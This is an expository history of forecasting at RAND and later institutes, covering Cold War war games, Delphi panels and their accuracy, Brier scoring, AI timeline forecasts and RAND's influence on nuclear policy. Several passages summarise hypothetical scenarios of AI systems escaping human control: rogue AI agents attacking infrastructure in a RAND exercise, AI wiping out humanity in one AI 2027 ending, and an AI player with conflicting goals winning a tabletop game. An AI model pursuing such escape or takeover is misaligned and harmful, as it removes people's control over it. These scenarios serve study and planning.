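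Little was fixed in advance except the starting situation. Teams for the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe submitted dated moves in writing. Referees rejected moves that a government could not really make, though players could dispute their rulings. The referees also decided what the other teams learned about a move, and could leak part of it or give out false information. A separate group called "Nature" supplied events that no government controls, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of leaders. The Soviet and European teams had to do what they thought their governments would do, while the American team could try any strategy it liked. If a sequence ended badly or dully, the referees could go back to an earlier date and play a different branch.

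In one sequence the Soviet team modernized its forces while conducting a peaceful foreign policy, which divided the Western alliance. The European players refused to spend heavily on defense until someone convinced them that the weapons and tactics would make sense. The French team's unstable commitments exasperated the Americans. The participants most valued the resulting analysis of the conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with its allies. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds.

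Emery attributes the difference between the two games to realism, arguing that players who felt responsible for the consequences became cautious. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that people who had demanded bold policies in print behaved as timidly in the game as the officials they had criticized. Players crossed the nuclear threshold in only two of 26 later games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which were modeled on the social scientists' version. This fits Emery's explanation, but the two RAND games also differed in their players, rules and purpose. Emery admits that the surviving records don't show why the mathematicians' players were so quick to use nuclear weapons. The players may have just been trying to see what would happen in the game.

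### What the designers claimed

*Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) claimed that the games educated their players, pointed to problems that needed research, and allowed analysts to test a strategy before it was used. The last claim is doubtful, because the games tested a strategy only against a colleague's idea of how a Soviet leader would act, and a referee judged whether it succeeded. Goldhamer had earlier said that he was not trying to develop a quick and effective way to test Cold War strategies.

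In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, RAND analysts Averch and Lavin (1964) described three games about imaginary crises in Europe. They concluded that crisis games predict poorly and, by themselves, are a doubtful basis for conclusions about crises. Players lack the knowledge and experience of real officials, particularly foreign ones, and feel less emotion and surprise. Their decisions also take effect at once, whereas a real president's own government may resist or obstruct his orders.

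The design of the game also affected the outcome, including how fast the crisis escalated. In one of the three games, each five-man team had two afternoons to agree on its plans, which was too little time. Averch and Lavin still thought the games were worth their moderate cost, because they produced hypotheses that analysts could test by other means.

Designers had to choose between free-form games and games with rigid rules. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) summarizes the complaints that nobody can replicate a free-form game and that a rigid one cannot explore anything its designer left out. Three years later, *Gaming* (Brewer, 1974) still listed validation methods among the problems that needed research.

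### Herman Kahn's scenarios

Herman Kahn, a consultant to the fourth round of the political game, became better known for writing scenarios. He once told SAC officers that they had no war plans, only "war-gasms". He wanted planners to consider wars that began in different ways, paused, and might still stop. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) works through a series of world wars, some real and some imaginary, each fought with the weapons of its time. *On Escalation* (1965) arranges conflict on a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out war. A scenario in which the fighting stops on a middle rung is a useful test of a war plan even if it never happens, because the planner has to say what the surviving forces would do next and who would negotiate.

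Averch and Lavin thought that a scenario's writer controls both sides, so nobody can surprise him, and that he faces few of the pressures that would limit a president in a crisis. They thought games partly avoid these problems.

Vivid detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely, because every added detail is one more thing that has to come true. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Adding five more steps that are just as likely lowers it to about 11 percent.

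Experts, too, can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second group's estimates were on average about three times as high, even though the first question covered every case in the second and many more.

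An outcome can be much more likely than any single scenario that leads to it. If there are 20 independent scenarios for a war and each has a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 33 percent. A critic who dismisses each scenario as improbable will miss this overall risk. This is a good reason to write several scenarios, as Kahn did, because a planner with only one is likely to prepare for its details.

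### "AI 2027" as a story

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and AI systems wipe out humanity; in the other, the company slows down and people keep control. Having two endings helps readers see which decision the authors think matters most, but both follow the same long chain of earlier events.

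In a footnote, the authors, who include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, explain that the story shows something like their "mode", the single most likely course of events, and that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. They have since revised their dates. A forecaster might, for example, give 2027 a 15 percent chance of being the year AGI arrives and every other year a smaller chance. The most likely year would then be 2027, but there would still be an 85 percent chance that AGI did not arrive that year.

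Detailed scenarios can nevertheless get a lot right. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite one that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which anticipated the rise of chatbots, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The list is impressive, though they judged the scenario's accuracy themselves.

### AI crises as tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, players talk through an imagined crisis. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are among the most frequently run on AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official among its 12 players, while another had only officials.

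In this exercise, RAND fixes far more in advance than Goldhamer and Speier did. The players act as the president's senior national security advisers in a near future much like the present, and a facilitator leads the meeting. In the first of two turns, they learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second, set a week later, they learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which are now spreading through the world's computer systems. It takes two hours and needs no preparation.

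The players spent much of their time trying to work out who was responsible, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation, perhaps over Taiwan. If an AI was acting alone, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They looked for steps that made sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted a way to shut down selected machines, but found that they didn't know which ones the government could shut down or how.

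These findings are useful to have before an emergency, but they depend on which emergency RAND chose. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a different crisis, and its proposals include better biological surveillance. Lists like these can't show which preparations to fund first.

RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine "Day After" AGI scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. The month-long game of April 1956 probably took more. RAND now reports hundreds of runs on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* and says the games help people test strategies. That claim is even harder to accept than it was in the 1950s, because RAND writes the second turn in advance and nobody plays the attacker, so no opponent can respond to the players' strategy.

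Other AI exercises do have opponents. In *Intelligence Rising*, players represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu (Gruetzemacher and Avin, 2025). The AI Futures Project also offers a tabletop exercise, which people can run themselves or have the project run for them (*About Us*). Players act as governments, AI companies and safety researchers, and one person plays the AI, whose goals are drawn at random and may conflict with the humans' goals. In one session, the organizers assumed that the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the humans paused AI development and won easily. In another, the organizers gave those qualities to China instead, and the AIs won easily. Two sessions are very few, but the starting assumption seems to have had a large effect on who won.

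None of these organizations appears to have published a test of whether playing improves anyone's judgment. RAND's notetakers record what players discuss and ask for, and at the end the facilitator invites players to reconsider their first decisions. A real test would randomly assign officials either to play or to read the same scenario for two hours, then give both groups an unfamiliar crisis and have judges grade their plans without knowing who had played. RAND has already completed hundreds of runs, so it could have found enough players for several such tests.

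## Expert forecasting, from the Delphi method to AI timelines

The Delphi method, RAND's best-known forecasting technique, kept experts apart instead of putting them in a room together as the crisis games did. A panel of experts answers the same questionnaire several times, and between rounds each expert sees an anonymous summary of the group's answers. RAND's staff distrusted committees, where people defend opinions they have already stated in public, follow the majority or give in to the best talker. An early RAND project had looked for ways to combine the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which anyone could check within a day. Most of the questions governments wanted answered could not be checked this way, and this became the method's main weakness.

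### Four rounds of questions

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) shows how the Delphi procedure worked. Theodore Gordon was a rocket engineer who advised RAND, and Olaf Helmer had helped design the mathematicians' Cold War game. In the first round, they asked one panel to name inventions and discoveries that the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. They sorted the replies into 49 possible events. In the second round, each expert divided 100 percentage points among several future periods for each event, to show when it might happen.

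From these numbers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the event an even chance. They then put the years in order. The median is the middle year. The interquartile range runs from the lower quartile to the upper quartile and holds the middle half of the answers, with a quarter earlier and a quarter later.

In the third round, the experts learned what the majority thought, and those who disagreed gave their reasons. In the fourth, the experts read these reasons and answered again. One reason was that mood-altering drugs would take fifty years or more to win acceptance, because research had barely begun and the public would react badly. The table shows the median for two of the events, with the interquartile range in brackets.

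| Event | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide, socially accepted use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

Both ranges shrank, but Gordon and Helmer could only guess why, because they had reworded the questions between rounds and the panel's membership had changed.

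Experts can also come to agree without becoming more accurate. Suppose five engineers estimate how many weeks a bridge repair will take, and the true answer is 90.

| | Estimates in weeks | Median | Interquartile range | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 | 40 | 30 to 60 | 44 |
| Second round | 30, 35, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 35 to 50 | 47 |

The interquartile range has halved, but the median is still 50 weeks too low. The engineer who said 100 weeks was nearly right, but moved to 60 after seeing the others' estimates. A manager who saw only the second round would probably rule out a repair of 90 weeks. The result would have been better if that engineer had explained that the steel would arrive late and the others had raised their estimates. Delphi therefore depends heavily on whether the experts exchange reasons or only numbers.

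RAND tested the method on questions with known answers. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that accuracy rose from round to round where it could be checked. For *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) gave 40 short-range prediction questions to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates, and could check the answers to 32. The spread of a group's answers was a better guide to its accuracy on these predictions than on almanac questions. These results are useful evidence for Delphi, although forecasting the next few months differs from forecasting the next fifty years.

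### How many bombs?

Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey first tried the method on a question about nuclear war. Seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs, each about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. The heise online article *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, though it describes the task more loosely as destroying the country.

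The experts' initial estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their final estimates ranged from 167 to 360. The highest estimate went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest.

RAND's report on the experiment is dated November 1951 and stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published an account, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, which described the method's purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. The experts came close to a consensus, but nobody knows whether their range of 167 to 360 bombs was a good estimate, because it has never been tested. Only one of the seven specialized in bomb damage to buildings.

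### The world of 1984, as seen from 1964

The long-range study was much larger. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 people replied to each one.

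When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the interquartile range of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. They also found a rough rule for how much experts disagree about distant events. If the median date was *x* years away, the interquartile range ran on average from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years away. For an event with a median date of 2000, the range was about 1988 to 2024.

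The panels expected that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, crews would have flown past Mars and Venus, and machines would translate between languages. They expected people to have landed on Mars by 2000. Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval.

That panel also produced what must be one of the first surveys of AI timelines. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". They then asked a narrower question, about when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995 and, after one more round, 1990, with a range of 1984 to 2000. Most of the disagreement had disappeared, but partly because the new question was easier. No computer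 could read and answer such a test by 2000, and language models became able to attempt one only in the 2020s.

### Scoring eleven of the forecasts

Selective examples can easily make the 1964 study look brilliant or foolish. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) is an informal retrospective published by RAND. It lists artificial organs and automatic translation among the successes and gravity control among the failures, without a rule for choosing examples.

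A fairer sample is Gordon and Helmer's list of forecasts from the science, automation and space panels that might matter for future weapons. They chose these before anyone knew the outcomes, though their choice probably favored exotic technology. The table below includes every item from that list with a median date of 2000 or earlier.

| Forecast | Median date and interquartile range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
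| Unmanned craft that can inspect and destroy satellites | 1967 (1967–1970) | Soviet test in 1968 |
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 (1967–1970) | 1969 |
| Astronauts inspecting satellites in orbit | 1970 (1970–1974) | 1966 if an old docking target counts, otherwise 1984 |
| Effective, simple and cheap birth control | 1970 (1970–1983) | By 1970 |
| New synthetic materials for ultralight construction | 1971 (1970–1978) | By the early 1970s, with carbon fiber and Kevlar |
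| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 (1970–1977) | Airliners, but still not all aircraft |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–1997) | Partly, in business, and later |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No power plant yet |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not yet |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not yet |
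| Commercial ballistic transport around the world | 2000 (1985–never) | Not yet |

All five events forecast for 1971 or earlier happened, most of them close to schedule. None of the six forecast for later dates has fully happened.

An event has an even chance of happening by its median date, so a good panel should miss about half of these dates. But Gordon and Helmer also asked each expert for the year by which they were 90 percent sure an event would happen, and found that it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median date. For fusion, which the panel expected in 22 years, that ratio gives about 40 years, or 2004. By the same calculation, the 90 percent dates for the first ten events in the table had all passed by 2018. About nine of the ten should have happened by now, but only five have, or six or seven on a generous reading, so the experts were too confident as well as too early.

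The near-term events were mostly projects that engineers had already started. Gordon and Helmer attributed the space panel's close agreement about the next 15 years to the space program's firm timetable. The panel seems to have assumed that such a program would continue, but governments did not sustain the spending that the Moon base and the Mars landing required.

The population panel erred in the other direction. It expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer's graph of the panel's forecast also showed a simple extrapolation of past growth, which was higher. The panel did very well on gene therapy. Its median date was 2000, the year French doctors reported the first clear success, in children born without working immune systems.

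### Sackman's critique and Helmer's defense

Gordon and Helmer listed many of the study's faults themselves. They thought that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, that experts had answered questions outside their own fields, and that too many people had joined or left the panels. They regretted not pressing dissenters harder for their reasons, because a dissenter may be right.

Ten years later, RAND published a much harsher verdict. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) judged the method by the standards psychologists apply to tests and surveys, such as how researchers choose their subjects and whether others can repeat the results. He concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He thought it might have some value for generating ideas informally, but otherwise wanted to replace it with rigorous questionnaires and experiments. His book *Delphi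 Critique* (1975) adds that experts and laymen mostly gave indistinguishable answers, and that the apparent consensus came from group suggestion.

The charge of group suggestion is plausible, given how the method works. Gordon and Helmer had conceded that feedback exerts a mild, anonymous social pressure, though they thought a meeting exerts more. Sackman's case for replacing Delphi with better techniques was weaker, because he relied on illustrative examples and did not compare Delphi with its rivals. Gordon and Helmer had already argued that Delphi should be judged by that comparison, since an official's private guess has most of the same faults and leaves no record.

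Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, defended the method without mentioning Sackman. He thought people had become disenchanted with forecasting because they expected certainty from it, when a good forecast should show a planner which uncertainty is unavoidable. As evidence, he cited a survey at the Institute for the Future, which he had helped to found, that looked back at earlier Delphi forecasts. Of the events that panels had given a 60 percent chance of happening by the time of the survey, about 60 percent had happened.

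That is a good result, but the survey dates from 1970, so it could include only forecasts that came due within a few years. In the sample above, those are the ones that turned out well. Helmer's evidence therefore supports Delphi for short-range technical forecasting, but is little help in judging the fifty-year forecasts he was defending.

One of the 1964 panelists had also objected that announcing any public forecast may change what happens, making an honest forecast impossible. Gordon and Helmer answered mathematically. Let *f*(*x*) be the true probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is *x*. The forecaster needs a number for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose a warning of war makes governments more careful, so that *f*(*x*) = 0.3 − 0.5*x*. If the forecaster announces 30 percent, the true probability falls to 15 percent. If the forecaster announces 20 percent, the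 true probability is also 20 percent, so a consistent forecast exists. A forecaster who wants to prevent a war may still prefer to announce a higher number.

### How to score a probability

The 1964 war panel put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10 percent. No such war happened, but that outcome is also consistent with a forecast of 1 percent or 30 percent, so it doesn't show that the forecast was good. Judging forecasters' accuracy requires many questions and a rule for scoring their answers.

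The most common rule for scoring forecasts is the Brier score. The forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the square of the difference between them, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's record is their average score over many questions.

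The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so reporting any other number makes the expected score worse.

Helmer's 60 percent figure measures only calibration, which is whether events happen as often as the forecaster says they will. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score rewards a forecaster who can tell the wet days from the dry ones.

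### What AI forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI. It recruited 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on the threats. Participants first made forecasts alone and then argued in teams, with rewards for accuracy and persuasion. Unlike the Delphi panels, they hardly converged on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster's final estimate was 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert's was 3 percent.

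In 2025 the institute scored the tournament questions that had come due. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, by 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. AI systems did it in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question is about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

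On this and three other measures of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. Both groups had expected slower progress. Over the whole set of questions, which covered much more than AI, neither group was clearly more accurate. Accuracy on the short-range questions was also not correlated with any particular view about extinction, so the scores can't settle that disagreement.

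The institute has since started a panel of more than 300 experts, who answer new questions about AI every month for three years. This resembles a Delphi study with a much longer timetable, and the shorter-range forecasts can be checked while the panel is still running.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports how long skilled people took to complete software and research tasks, from a few seconds to many hours, and how AI models did on the same tasks. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The best model of early 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, and the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

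If the doubling time is *d* months, a horizon of *h* hours grows to *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. At METR's seven-month doubling time, one hour in February 2025 should have become a little over three hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for a model released that month was more than ten hours, although the margin of error was very wide because METR was running out of tasks long enough to test it. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Extrapolating METR's trend would have given a more accurate forecast than the superforecasters made in 2022, but it would still have been too low.

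The measure is based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs, and the horizon at an 80% success rate is several times shorter. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check, while much office work has neither.

Members of the AI Futures Project made the opposite error, at least at first. When they graded *AI 2027* against the events of 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in their story. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. In spring 2026 they moved their dates earlier, as coding agents improved faster than they had expected.

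So forecasters of measurable AI abilities have mostly expected too little, though *AI 2027* is a prominent exception for its first year. The 1964 panels mostly expected too much, but an official who therefore added twenty years to any technologist's date would have done badly on AI since 2022. Forecasts of AI's wider effects, such as mass unemployment or loss of human control, are harder to judge because many are not due yet and some have no agreed test.

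### Records and corrections

The modern forecasts are easier to check than the old ones, though the difference is smaller than it first appears.

| Forecast | Dated? | Public? | Scored? | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing estimate, 1951 | No | After about ten years | Impossible | No |
| Long-range study, 1964 | Yes | Yes | In part, by Helmer's later institute | A second study followed in 1969 |
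| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the organizers | The newer panel asks fresh questions |
| METR's time horizons | The trend implies dates | Yes | Each new model tests the trend | METR updates its estimates |
| AI Futures Project | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its own members | Several times |

Gordon and Helmer did better than their reputation suggests, because they published their dates, quartiles and questionnaires, which lets others still grade their forecasts. But they didn't set a rule in advance for deciding whether an event had happened. "Widespread use of automatic decision-making" could have come true in 1979, in 2010 or never, depending on the judge. Modern tournament organizers write such rules before anyone forecasts. The arrival of AGI is hard to forecast partly because people still disagree about what would count as AGI.

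Frequent revision also makes a forecaster's record harder to judge. A forecaster who changes a date every few months will eventually be close to the truth, because the later revisions are made when the event is nearer and easier to predict. A government that relied on the first date needs to know how wrong that date was. The AI Futures Project's grading of its own 2025 predictions is valuable because it assesses them as they were first written. It would be more convincing if someone outside the project had done it. The same is true of the 1970 check of the Delphi forecasts, which Helmer's colleagues carried out.

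## How the institutes' work reached nuclear policy

RAND had no authority over the bomber force, so its studies changed policy only when someone with authority acted on them. Its staff influenced decisions mainly by briefing officers repeatedly, working with allies inside the Air Force, appealing to officials above those who had turned them down, taking government jobs and writing for the public. The most famous example is Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases. The official histories describe a more limited success than the popular version, in which the Air Force eventually accepted everything he recommended.

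### What the Air Force did with the bases study

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a follow-up to the bases study, describes how the work began. The Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked the original questions in the summer of 1951. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, asked RAND to speed up the work. Wohlstetter's team finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed it throughout the Air Staff and at several commands.

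The RAND team's first summary, dated March 1953, was only 32 pages long. By September, an Air Staff committee had written its own analysis of the findings. By the time the full report came out in April 1954, many of the key officers had already heard the argument and responded to it.

Prasad and Schneider write that LeMay fought the recommendations because he feared losing some of his control over the bombers. In their account, Wohlstetter went around him to Defense Secretary Charles Wilson and General Nathan Twining, who accepted the study "in full". They call Twining the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but he was running the Air Force when the full report appeared and did not become chairman until 1957.

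The larger problem is that the Air Force did not do what RAND recommended. According to Vick and Ashby, it chose to refuel the bombers in the air instead of on the ground overseas, because its leaders believed, correctly, that the government would pay the higher cost. Soviet hydrogen bombs also made refueling stops near the Soviet Union more dangerous, and LeMay wanted more long-range B-52s and no dependence on overseas bases. If that was his view, he was more eager than RAND to stop relying on those bases, and he probably objected to the rest of the plan.

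James Digby, a RAND veteran, writes in RAND's anniversary volume that the Air Force "resisted the recommendations at the time" but heeded them later. He gives the example of Henry Rowen, one of Wohlstetter's co-authors, who around 1960 successfully argued for moving the Atlas, an early ICBM, from an above-ground launcher to an underground silo. RAND had every reason to claim complete success, so the fact that two of its own histories do not is good evidence that its success was incomplete.

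| RAND's advice | What the Air Force did |
|---|---|
| Keep the bombers in the United States in peacetime | Mostly agreed, but had begun moving that way before the full report, and kept some B-47s on alert overseas |
| Refuel them on the ground overseas | Chose air refueling |
| Improve warning and get bombers off the ground faster | Built more radar and put part of the force on alert |
| Build shelters for bombers against missile attack (1956) | Relied mainly on warning, alert and dispersal |
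| Protect missiles in hardened sites | Put later Atlas missiles underground |

Wohlstetter and his colleagues clearly did not think they had won. In 1956 RAND still thought the bombers were badly exposed and proposed about fifty more measures, costing roughly 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense. It also complained that high-level war games had given officials false comfort. In the games, a Soviet attack devastated the United States but SAC still struck back, largely because the designers had fixed the amount of warning in advance, even though a sensible attacker would have tried to fly around the radar. Three years later, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) were still asking the Air Force to spread out its "highly concentrated" B-47s as an emergency measure.

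By then Wohlstetter had taken his case to the public. His 1954 report had not explicitly discussed how vulnerable bombers affected the risk of war, but he discussed this in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which RAND issued in 1958 and *Foreign Affairs* published in 1959. The article reached many people who could not read secret reports, but it also reopened the argument about bases. Major General Dale Smith, who commanded an air division in Okinawa, cited it as an example of people running down overseas bases. *On the Value of Overseas Bases* (Wohlstetter, 1960) summarizes Smith's case. Smith thought that withdrawal could be fatal to the free world and that missiles at overseas bases would present an attacker with a dilemma, since destroying them first would give the United States extra warning. Wohlstetter replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine with *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas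 Bases*, where he complained that people had misunderstood his position and tried to show where he and Smith agreed.

RAND also taught the bases study to officials. *Analysis for military decisions* (Quade, 2000) reprints the lectures from a RAND course for decision-makers that used the study as a case history. This probably helped spread the story of its success.

The Air Force would probably have moved most of its bombers back to bases in the United States even without RAND's study. The B-52 could fly much farther than the B-47, and by early 1953 senators were complaining about the cost and politics of overseas bases. The Secretary of the Air Force had been worrying about the safety of SAC's bases since at least 1951, and the Air Force's own analysts later studied whether radar would detect a sneak attack on SAC. But without the study, the Air Force might have taken longer to protect the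 bombers at their home bases. Vick and Ashby credit the study with convincing Air Force leaders that the problem was urgent. The evidence for this is moderate. The Air Force asked for the study, examined it closely and then followed several of its recommendations, but growing Soviet nuclear power also gave it reason to make those changes.

### Coded locks

Spreading weapons out and keeping bombers ready to take off make both harder to destroy, but they also give more people a chance to use the weapons by mistake or without orders. One remedy was the "fail-safe" procedure, which let bombers take off on a warning but required them to turn back unless they received a further order to attack. Prasad and Schneider credit Wohlstetter with the idea and say it proved its value in 1980, when a faulty computer chip produced a false warning of a Soviet strike. But nobody ordered an attack, so the incident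 did not test whether the procedure would have stopped one.

Another remedy was a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, led a study of how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or be set off by an unauthorized person, such as a mentally disturbed officer. Wohlstetter and Rowen addressed the same danger in a memorandum dated May 1, 1959. They wanted firmer control over weapons that were becoming more numerous and more scattered, perhaps through the wide use of "locking devices requiring coded combinations", with military commands holding the codes. The suggestion takes up part of one sentence in the summary, and most of the memorandum covers other subjects.

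The locks came to the president's attention by a different route. In December 1960, members of a congressional committee on atomic energy toured bases in Europe and found allied planes on alert with American bombs aboard and very little to stop the crews from using them. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, were already working on a suitable lock. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces.

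Surviving dated documents show that RAND argued early for better control of nuclear weapons, but the evidence that its arguments caused Kennedy's order to install locks is weak. The order applied to weapons in Europe, which Congress had worried about, while Wohlstetter and Rowen were writing mainly about American forces for an all-out war. Kennedy would probably have ordered the same locks at about the same time if RAND had never raised the subject.

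### The "no cities" doctrine

In the late 1950s, some officers and civilians, especially outside the Air Force, argued for "minimum deterrence". They thought a small, well-protected force aimed at Soviet cities would be enough to prevent a war. One common standard was the ability to kill about 10 million people. Wohlstetter and Rowen pointed out that the 135 largest Soviet cities held about 40 million, so meeting this standard meant killing a quarter of their inhabitants. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered.

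Wohlstetter and Rowen also argued that deterrence depends on what an attacker expects to happen if he waits. In a severe crisis, Soviet leaders might fear that the United States was about to strike first and kill 150 million people. Attacking first and losing 10 million could then look like the smaller risk. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted several war plans for different circumstances, some of them aimed at Soviet military forces. They agreed with supporters of minimum deterrence on one point, that the United States should hold some weapons back after its first response to help it end the war.

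William Kaufmann, a RAND political scientist, developed this kind of thinking into a briefing in 1959 and 1960. Under the "no cities" doctrine that followed, the United States would at first attack Soviet forces and spare Soviet cities. It would hold back enough weapons to threaten those cities, which would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American ones. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, explained the doctrine privately to the NATO allies in Athens in May 1962 and publicly at Ann Arbor, Michigan, that June.

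The Air Force and McNamara each had their own reasons for wanting the doctrine. Attacking military targets takes more weapons than attacking cities, which helped the Air Force in its competition with the Navy's missile submarines. Wohlstetter and Rowen assured readers of their summary that the Air Force would keep "the major role" in preparing for general war. McNamara used the Ann Arbor speech to argue against small national nuclear forces, such as the one France was building, because a war fought in this controlled way needed a single commander.

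He soon backed away from the doctrine. The Air Force had begun to cite it when asking for more missiles. Critics also objected that a force able to destroy Soviet missiles in retaliation could destroy even more of them in a first strike, which would give Soviet leaders reason to fear one. In the Pentagon, Air Force Brigadier General Glenn Kent spent most of a year comparing ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, including weapons, air and missile defenses, and fallout shelters. Kent writes in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such program by enlarging its attack, and at lower cost. He credits this finding with shifting policy toward second-strike capability, though memoirs often overstate their subjects' influence.

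Kennedy's advisers disliked the war plan they had inherited, which would have used almost the whole nuclear force at once. Without RAND, they would probably still have demanded more options, but McNamara's speeches would have been quite different. The evidence for RAND's influence is therefore strong on what officials said, moderate on the options they added to the war plan, and very weak on what a president would have done in a war.

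### The Whiz Kids and program budgeting

RAND had its most direct influence when its staff joined the government. Just before he took office in 1961, McNamara closely read *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) by Charles Hitch and Roland McKean. According to Digby, the book led him to recruit Hitch, Rowen and the economist Alain Enthoven. Journalists called McNamara's young civilian analysts the "Whiz Kids". Wohlstetter and Rowen had thanked Hitch, Enthoven and Kaufmann for criticism and advice in their 1959 memorandum, so several of McNamara's advisers had already argued over its contents at RAND.

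Hitch became the Pentagon's comptroller and introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System. Until then, each service had mostly drawn up its own budget under headings such as personnel, construction and equipment. These budgets showed what the Navy spent on ships, but not what the country spent on its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hitch's system grouped forces by purpose, whichever service owned them, so bombers, ICBMs and missile submarines all went into one program. It also projected the forces' costs several years ahead.

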